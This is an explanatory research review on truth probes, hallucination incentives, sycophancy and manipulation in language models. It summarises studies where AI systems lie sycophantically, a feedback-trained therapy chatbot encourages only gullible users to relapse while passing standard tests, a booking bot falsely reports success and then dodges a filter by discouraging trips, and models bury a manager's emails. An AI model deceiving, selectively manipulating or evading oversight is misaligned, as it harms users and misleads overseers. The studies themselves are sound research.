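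An early experiment with such checks was encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually still recover the right answer. But these models had to answer correctly whenever "Bob" was absent, so they still needed to keep the truth available, which may not be necessary for a model trained on a flawed reward.

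### When predicting text rewards a model for tracking truth

Next-word prediction doesn't reward truth directly. If a text repeats a myth, a model lowers its loss by predicting the myth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that next-word prediction rewards truth indirectly, because true statements tend to appear near true statements and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

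A test of the idea used a tiny invented language in which every text consists of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and both are random otherwise. True and false texts have the same style, so a model can detect a false one only by comparing the first attribute with what it has memorised.

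A model that ignores the first attribute has to hedge on the second in every text. One that uses it can be certain of the correct attribute after a truth and spread its bets evenly after a falsehood. When there are many possible attributes, this saves an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text. The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are, 0.01 bits if 99.9% are, and zero if all are. It would also be zero if the two attributes were true or false independently of each other, because the first would then give no information about the second. The false texts are the contrast cases, and they reward the model for separating truth from falsehood only because falsehoods come in groups.

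Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on texts that were 99% true, using 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was false. A linear probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or a million texts. The change was abrupt, and at roughly the same time the model stopped predicting a correct attribute after a false one. The separation appeared later when 99.9% of the texts were true and did not appear at all when every text was true.

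The model detects falsehoods by recalling the attribute that belongs with the first subject and subtracting the attribute that the text contains. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a list of small numbers. The next step rescales every such list to the same overall size, which magnifies whatever remains, including the prediction for the second subject. The model is therefore more confident in that prediction after a truth than after a falsehood. In a still simpler version, where attention was fixed to include the first pair, this mechanism appeared even without any false texts. When the attention was trainable, the model learned not to attend to the first pair, which was useless if every text was true.

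The evidence that real text has the necessary pattern is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened, and an accurate article can report that a strike did not take place. Llama-3-8B, a real language model, behaved as the theory predicts. It gave the correct ending of a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations in one layer towards the average for true statements raised that probability again, so this model's truth direction affects its output.

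In the toy language, a "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject. If nearly all texts repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would classify the misconception as true and the correction as false. A large model might do better by learning which kinds of writer are usually right, though the toy model doesn't test this. Prediction trains a model to separate claims that agree with most of its training text from claims that don't. This matches the distinction between true and false only on subjects that most writers get right.

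### Five kinds of truth and one kind of lie

Whether a model has one notion of truth or several matters to anyone who wants to use a probe as a lie detector. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) assembled five kinds of true and false statements. Four were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and the fifth described ethical and unethical behaviour.

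They also collected lies that Llama-3.3-70B told to please a user. They asked it questions about science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in the subject, and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a sycophantic lie. They paired each such lie with a case where the question and biography were the same, but the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one. In another dataset, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements counted as lies there because they broke that instruction.

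Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others, but they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic lies and on statements by the pretend liar. A probe trained on the pretend liar scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements as more truthful than true ones. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone.

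A probe can miss a signal that is present in the activations. Suppose two numbers in the activations carry information about truth. The first is +1 for a truth and −1 for a falsehood, whatever the subject. The second is +3 for factual truths and −3 for factual falsehoods, but for sycophantic answers to an opinionated user it varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 3. A probe that weights each number by how strongly it separates factual statements gives the second number three times the weight of the first. It never makes a mistake on factual statements. On sycophantic answers, its score is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 9, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. Training on both kinds of example would show that the first number is enough.

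Something similar seems to happen in the real model. Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction, *a*, with the direction *b* of a probe trained on the test dataset:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction. Without Σ, this is the ordinary cosine similarity, which weights all 8,192 dimensions equally even though the activations vary appreciably in fewer than 100. The weighted version accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary version.

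They also found both general and dataset-specific directions in the same model. The best direction from a probe trained on all the datasets classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After they removed several such directions from the activations, new probes could still separate true from false within one dataset but did little better than chance on the others.

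Post-training made the transfer to sycophantic lies worse. For this comparison, the probes learned from four of the five kinds of truth.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Qwen models showed a similar pattern. The representation of sycophantic lies had apparently moved away from that of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest this may explain why assistants are more sycophantic than their base models. The shift could equally result from learning to flatter, since no experiment has reversed it to see whether the sycophancy goes away.

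In these models, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones that sound right, so the models represent the two differently. But the probe has to be trained on examples where what is true differs from what sounds right. A list of plain facts has no such examples, because its true statements are also the ones a reader would expect.

Two doubts remain about what the successful probes detect. The label "lie" depends on the model's first answer, but the model may have revised its estimate after hearing from someone with a doctorate, so a probe trained on those examples could be detecting deference instead of falsehood. The probe trained on everything could also be adding up several separate detectors. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because pushing the smaller Llama model's activations along specific truth directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers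 to factual questions, by an average of 0.05 in log probability, while pushing along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The evidence that the models carry information about truth in many forms is good, and much stronger than the evidence that they have one concept of truth which they use everywhere.

### What a probe can mistake for truth

Negation gives a clear example of a probe that has learned the wrong thing. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, ranking nearly every falsehood above nearly every truth. These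 probes had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled both forms, so the model does separate truth from association, but only after more processing.

The probes failed in a different way on harder statements. Some were claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, and even one trained on the longer lists reached only 0.82. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The model may not have computed whether such a statement was true by the time it reached the full stop, leaving little for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, none of which write out their reasoning first, so current assistants may do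 much better.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the researchers put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Direct questions also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic had transferred poorly to simple facts, but scored an average of 0.96 on them when the prompts included direct questions.

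Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, show what happens when the examples used to calculate a truth direction include no falsehoods. They calculated two directions from fifty science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The first was the average difference between the model's activations for a question with its correct answer and for the same question with no answer. The second was the average difference between its activations for correct and wrong answers. They then used each direction to choose answers to new questions, and compared the results with choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability.

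| Model | Highest probability | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The first direction was much more consistent from question to question, but it captured "answer-ness", the change that occurs when any answer follows a question. Consistency was therefore a poor sign that the researchers had found the right concept. Subtracting the contrast cases, which were wrong answers, removed whatever correct and wrong answers had in common. In one layer of the Llama model, however, the two directions almost coincided, and both worked fairly well.

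The directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular in two of these three models, which the paper interprets as separate notions of correctness. That interpretation has weaker support than the comparison in the table because it rests partly on ordinary cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether probes transfer. The science direction also failed on the questions about misconceptions, but a failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction.

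Another approach is to restrict what a probe can learn. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer questions as honest characters, such as a fact-checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They found the directions in which the characters' activations differed most and trained probes that could use only the top three. These probes usually transferred better between datasets about deception than probes that used the full activations. This fits the idea that models learn truthfulness partly by learning what kinds of people write truthful text, although the experiment used only two models and a few characters.

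### Being unsure and being wrong

A false answer can sound right to a reader and also get a high probability from the model. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that distinguish these confident mistakes from confident correct answers. They sorted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions by correctness and confidence. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

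In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features were more active when the model was unsure, 255 were more active when it was confidently wrong, and 102 responded to both. Switching off a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. Features linked only to being wrong had far less effect, and about two-thirds of those tested had almost none, so the model contained information about its mistakes that it made little use of.

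The division between the groups is less firm than the counts suggest. When the researchers loosened the cut-off between "confident" and "unsure", only 7.5% of the features for being wrong stayed in their category, and most of the others moved into the mixed group. The mixed features were the most useful in practice. Using three of them to decide when the model should decline to answer raised its accuracy from 62% to 81%, and the model answered 53% of the questions. A model of this size could therefore have avoided many of its mistakes by using information it already contained.

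### Why grading rewards a plausible guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models so rarely use that information to decline to answer. "Hallucination" is the usual name for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

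Part of the explanation lies in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. They imagine a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

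where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is and is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, the middle term is about 1/364. If a model has no basis for telling a person's real birthday from any other date, it misclassifies close to half of the test set, and the formula then implies that nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

We can estimate how many facts are missing from the training data by counting those that appear exactly once. If there are many, many more probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species once each has probably missed others. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This failure differs from merging two concepts, because the model may have a good concept of truth and still have no way to apply it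 to an arbitrary date.

A language model that doesn't know an answer could still say so. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well how likely their answers are to be correct, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages them from admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

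Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses on all 40 and gets 4 right.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesser | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

On a leaderboard that reports accuracy, the guesser wins despite 36 false statements, so the grading is another misdirected signal.

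If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose "open rubric" tests, which state the penalty in advance. A good model should then guess freely when there is no penalty and decline to answer more often as the penalty rises. They want developers to change the grading of the main benchmarks, because separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

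This argument about incentives leaves open how much of the problem grading causes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Their influence depends on developers training and selecting models to do well on them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. The other is a proof that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. The proof seems less relevant to bluffing, because a model can avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know."

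Honesty, as Friedl and colleagues define it in their work on latent knowledge, wouldn't solve this problem either. They count an answer as honest if it is the one to which the AI assigns the highest probability. A model that names a birthday could therefore be honest even if it gave that date a probability of only 1%, as long as it rated no other date more probable. A reader who took the date for a fact would still be misled.

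Recent models still guess often, some considerably more than others. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave about 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one, and Claude about 0.63. That would mean roughly 60% of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, compared with 39% of Claude's. These rates depend heavily on how hard the questions were, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5, so they are better evidence that models differ than of how often today's assistants guess. They also include both mistakes that a model had some internal sign of and mistakes it had no way to detect. Better grading would reduce only the first kind.

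## Do language models separate helping people from flattering or manipulating them?

Researchers can check a model's answer about someone's birthday against a birth certificate, but there is no document they can use to determine whether an answer helped someone or manipulated them, partly because people disagree about what manipulation is.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have proposed three main accounts of manipulation. In the first, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as when a casino removes its clocks so that gamblers lose track of time. Lies are hard to fit into this account, because someone who believes a lie may still reason well from it. In the second, manipulation is trickery that leads people into mistakes, such as believing something false or feeling guilty when they've done nothing wrong. This covers lies and insincere flattery, but not nagging, which can wear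 down someone who sees what is going on. In the third, manipulation is pressure that makes refusing unpleasant but, unlike coercion, leaves the person a real choice. This fits nagging better, but it doesn't cover all lies, because a lie needn't put pressure on anyone.

Researchers who test AI models need a definition they can apply to transcripts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and reasons the person can examine. The definition covers both bypassing reason and trickery. Pressure appears among the eight manipulative cues the researchers look for, which include appeals to guilt and pressure to conform.

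Other researchers draw the boundary of manipulation differently. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) use much the same definition but omit the word "deliberately", because they judge only what a model writes or does and make no claims about its intentions. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) count sycophancy as a form of manipulation, whereas flattery isn't one of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues. An assistant that praised every business plan could therefore count as manipulative under *CogManip* but not under Akbulut and colleagues' cues.

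Helping and manipulating may also overlap. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) treat whether something is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions. An assistant that secretly steers a lonely user towards seeing friends may be manipulating them for their own good.

### One sentence, four situations

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant about a language course, and it answers, "I'd sign up tonight, because the price goes up tomorrow." Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the price really is going up and on what the assistant is there to do.

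| | The price will go up | The price will stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant's goal is to save the user money** | A helpful warning | An honest mistake, if it had good evidence |
| **The assistant's goal is to sell the course to anyone** | Disputed | Manipulation through false urgency |

In the disputed case, a model with a hidden sales goal warns the user about a deadline, and the warning is true and can be checked. Someone who thinks of manipulation as trickery might not object unless the warning exaggerates the deadline's importance. Shen and colleagues would consider the hidden sales goal itself a sign of manipulation.

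Someone labelling training data who sees only the reply has to give all four cases the same label. If the labeller could also see the price history and the assistant's instructions, which may have been in the assistant's prompt, they could label three of the four correctly. For the disputed case, the developers have to choose a definition, because labellers who know all the facts may still disagree. Yue and colleagues trained 14 annotators on shared guidelines and had two of them score each of 1,680 conversations, but acknowledge that judging covert manipulation still involves subjective interpretation.

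A model that treats the disputed case inconsistently may therefore have learned the concept about as well as people have. Failures are more worrying in cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as when a model encourages a recovering addict to take drugs.

### Agreement, false agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for some of the simpler distinctions, those between sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement if it agrees with a user who says 6. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the user is right. The researchers used only arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

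The direction for each behaviour was the average activation over examples that showed it minus the average over the other examples. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout the network.

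They then steered each model by adding a multiple of one direction to its activations while it answered. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour they steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
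| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that the models don't merge the three behaviours. It is weaker evidence that each has its own mechanism, because a general signal for agreement and a signal for falsehood could together produce much the same pattern. Suppose the activations contain one number that is 1 when the answer agrees with the user and −1 when it doesn't, and another that is *s* when the answer is false and −*s* when it is true:

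sycophantic agreement: (1, s)

genuine agreement: (1, −s)

correct disagreement: (−1, −s)

If the three are equally common, subtracting the average of the other two gives the direction (1, 2s) for sycophantic agreement and (1, −s) for genuine agreement. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 when *s* is 0.05 and 0.08 when *s* is 0.65. The similarity can therefore fall almost to zero just because the signal for falsehood gets stronger in later layers. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, and the same question is also the difficulty with probes for sycophantic lies.

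The separation was less clear in more realistic tests. On questions about popular misconceptions, steering towards sycophantic agreement still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. In longer conversations, steering in the same direction made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

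Vennemeyer and colleagues also didn't separate deserved from undeserved praise in their experiment, so their praise direction may only detect compliments. A model could have such a direction and still be unable to tell an honest compliment on a good business plan from flattery about a bad one.

### A sycophancy direction that suppresses the truth

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, seems at first to find the opposite. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B both sides of each topic in separate conversations. For example, one user said cats are better than dogs, another said the reverse, and each asked whether the model agreed. If it agreed with both more than 60% of the time, Buchan classified the topic as sycophantic. Testing only one side would have made some stable preferences look like sycophancy. The model nearly always agreed that books are better than films, for instance, but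 it usually disagreed that films are better than books.

To reduce sycophancy, Buchan subtracted the average activations for agreement from those for disagreement and steered the model with the result. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%. But the direction had captured agreement in general, so the model also became 14% to 20% less likely (depending on which statements one counts) to agree with established facts, such as that the Earth is round.

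Even so, the model's activations differed between sycophantic and factual agreement. Buchan found the main directions in which activations varied within each kind, and the two sets of directions overlapped about half as much as when the same examples were split at random. The steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets. The difference between the sets might partly reflect subject matter, since most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste and the factual ones were science and history.

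The two studies don't really conflict, because they compared different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated a direction for sycophantic agreement by contrasting it with genuine agreement, among other examples. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, which mostly cancels the difference between kinds of agreement. In the example with two numbers, this gives a direction of (2, s), which is mainly agreement. Buchan also worked at layer 8, fairly early in the network, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost aligned in early layers. The two studies also used "sycophantic" for different behaviour. In one, the model endorsed a wrong answer to a sum it could do correctly, while in the other it mostly agreed with opinions that have no right answer.

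It is less clear why steering affected opinions so much more than facts. Before steering, the model agreed with both kinds of statement about 95% of the time, and Buchan suspects that the difference arises as the model writes its answer. A simpler possibility is that the model was more certain about the facts. Twenty trials per statement are too few to distinguish an answer the model gives 99% of the time from one it gives 99.99% of the time, but the second should be much harder to overturn.

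Buchan's prompts also show how much sycophancy can depend on context. The model agreed with both sides when the prompt told it to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% when a neutral prompt asked the same questions, and to 2% when the prompt described the model as an expert.

Language models may also distinguish between motives for sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had Gemma-2 agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier that read only the answers identified the motive 57.8% of the time, while probes on the model's activations identified it every time from layer 14 on. But the researchers produced these motives by giving the model different personas, so a probe could succeed by detecting the persona in the prompt. When they removed the personas and varied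 only the social situation, the probes still scored 96.7%, though they may have detected the situation rather than the motive.

All of these experiments concern agreement or praise, so they don't show whether a model represents the difference between persuading someone with good reasons and manipulating them. Testing that would require pairs of messages, one giving good reasons and one manipulative, that are equally persuasive and friendly.

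### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Behaviour provides more direct evidence about manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to earn approval from users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies. In each round, they collected new conversations and trained the assistant on those with especially good or bad ratings.

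In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again. Some users were independent and gave high ratings to good advice. Others, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and gave high ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice.

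A simple calculation shows why training favoured this. Suppose independent users approve only of good advice and gameable users approve only of encouragement.

| What the assistant does | Approvals from 98 independent users | Approvals from 2 gameable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 98 | 2 | 100 |

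The assistant still gave good advice to most users. It also picked up on differences between users, even when their profiles no longer described them as gullible. If it had merged helping with pleasing in its behaviour, it would have treated gameable users and other users alike. Training therefore left it able to tell good advice from bad. The conversations with gameable users did contain cases where helping and pleasing differed, but the ratings rewarded pleasing, so collecting more ratings from the same users would strengthen the wrong signal.

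The experiment doesn't show that the assistant represented its behaviour as manipulation. The rule "Write whatever this user will approve of" also fits all the ratings, and a model can follow it by predicting the user's reaction, without judging whether the advice is harmful. When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often openly willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

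The behaviour is hard to notice when a model targets only certain users. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests don't include the users it had learned to exploit. Adding general safety examples to the training data improved models' scores on such tests but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

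A model can also learn to avoid what a filter catches without learning to avoid manipulation. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a flight and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

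The researchers simulated the users and had another model write their profiles so that the two groups would differ. Real users may be harder to tell apart. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment is convincing evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often commercial assistants learn it.

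### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says the updated model praised virtually any idea and sometimes supported users' delusions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

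Before the release, OpenAI tried the update with a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings. The users seemed to like the model. However, a reply that pleased people without helping them could do well in this trial, just as it could under the new reward in training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

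OpenAI first tried to reduce the sycophancy by changing the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. If that helped, the updated model could still write less sycophantic replies without further training. But OpenAI doesn't report how much the new instructions helped, and the update had changed too many things at once to show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

### What the 2026 evaluations found

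Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them one way. In one version, the model was instructed to use manipulative cues. In the other, it received only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read cards with arguments instead.

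In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when its instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. The model could therefore vary its use of these tactics, but having a goal was enough to produce some of them. The experiment can't show how often the model would use them without a hidden goal, because no participants talked to a version without one. Another language model counted the cues, and it couldn't always have known whether a warning was justified.

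More manipulation didn't reliably lead to more influence. On policy questions, both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. People were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap when 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The assistant had a harmful hidden goal for some participants, such as making them more dependent on it, a well-meant hidden goal for others, and no hidden goal for the rest. The researchers compared scores from several existing manipulation tests with how far participants' beliefs moved. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero, and the highest was 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. GPT-4o did better when asked to predict the change directly, with a correlation of 0.46. Transcripts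 therefore contain information about belief change that a label such as "manipulative" misses.

*CogManip* tested 13 models with simulated users in 1,000 four-turn scenarios. An AI judge scored the models' use of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first lowered its scores for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Instructing it to pursue a particular outcome raised the same scores by 0.70 and 0.36. GPT-5.4's main scores hardly changed in either direction. At least in DeepSeek-V3.2, some of the manipulation depended on the instructions and could be reduced without further training.

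Zaman and colleagues varied the instructions more systematically, testing six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. In one task, a model sorted a manager's email under hidden instructions that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic. They measured how much more often the model buried those messages than others. When the prompt permitted this, the difference ranged from 25 to 72 percentage points in four of the models. When the prompt forbade it, the difference was under 6 points in every model except Llama 3.3 70B, where it was about 20. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever buried the messages under any instructions. GPT-5.5 did so slightly when the prompt encouraged it to be selfish, but not when the prompt openly permitted burying them. Most of these models could follow the boundary when it was stated, but they could have done so without any concept of manipulation,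 because the prompt told them not to let a message's topic affect how they handled it.

The models that manipulated most in one task generally weren't the ones that manipulated most in another. Across five of the tasks, the average rank correlation was only 0.055, and pairs of tasks ranged from −0.60 to about 0.55. With six models, each correlation is imprecise. The tasks also measured different things. One counted misleading answers about a product, another measured how little a model contributed to a shared pool, and a debate task measured how well a model could persuade a jury of a false claim the researchers had assigned. A model can be persuasive in a debate and honest with customers, so some of the disagreement between rankings probably comes from using the word "manipulation" for all three.

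## How can missing distinctions be found and taught?

When developers know which distinction a model is missing, they can sometimes teach it with a little data. Training on swapped captions made CLIP much better at using word order, and training on 50 careful answers about privacy undid the context confusion. In both cases the researchers already knew what to contrast. Developers can't label a contrast case they haven't thought of, so they first have to find cases outside the training data where several rules that fit the data give different answers.

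### Training a network to disagree with itself

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose learning several rules at once and choosing between them afterwards. In their example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could go by the animal or by the background, and labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert would show which rule is right. Their method, DivDis, searches an unlabelled collection for such photographs.

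The "diversify" stage trains one network with several output layers, called heads, which share all the layers below. Every head learns to label the training photographs correctly. Training also pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, where one head's answer doesn't help predict another's.

Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could reverse the other's answers on the unlabelled photographs while using the same feature. Suppose these four kinds of unlabelled photograph are equally common.

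| Unlabelled photograph | Animal head | Background head | Reversed animal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Cow |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Cow |

The background head agrees with the animal head half the time, so its answers give no information about the animal head's, and the mutual information is 0 bits. The reversed head always disagrees, so the animal head's answers can be worked out exactly from its answers, and the mutual information is 1 bit. DivDis minimises mutual information, which discourages both copies and reversals. An optional term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

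In the "disambiguate" stage, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and the head that gets the most right becomes the final classifier. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. A person can also choose the head without new labels, by checking which part of a picture each head responds to.

DivDis was tested on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, after every training image whose background didn't match the bird had been removed. It scored 82.4% on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately in the ordinary way and then combined. Using the extra labels to pick the better of those two networks raised their score only to 36.0%, probably because both had learned much the same rule. With four labels, DivDis also beat last-layer retraining with 128, although DivDis had the advantage of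 the unlabelled photographs.

On the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, where ordinary networks ignore the vehicle, DivDis scored over 75% when the vehicle determined the right answer, while the other methods did no better than chance. On a more practical task, detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled data, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used the same unlabelled images.

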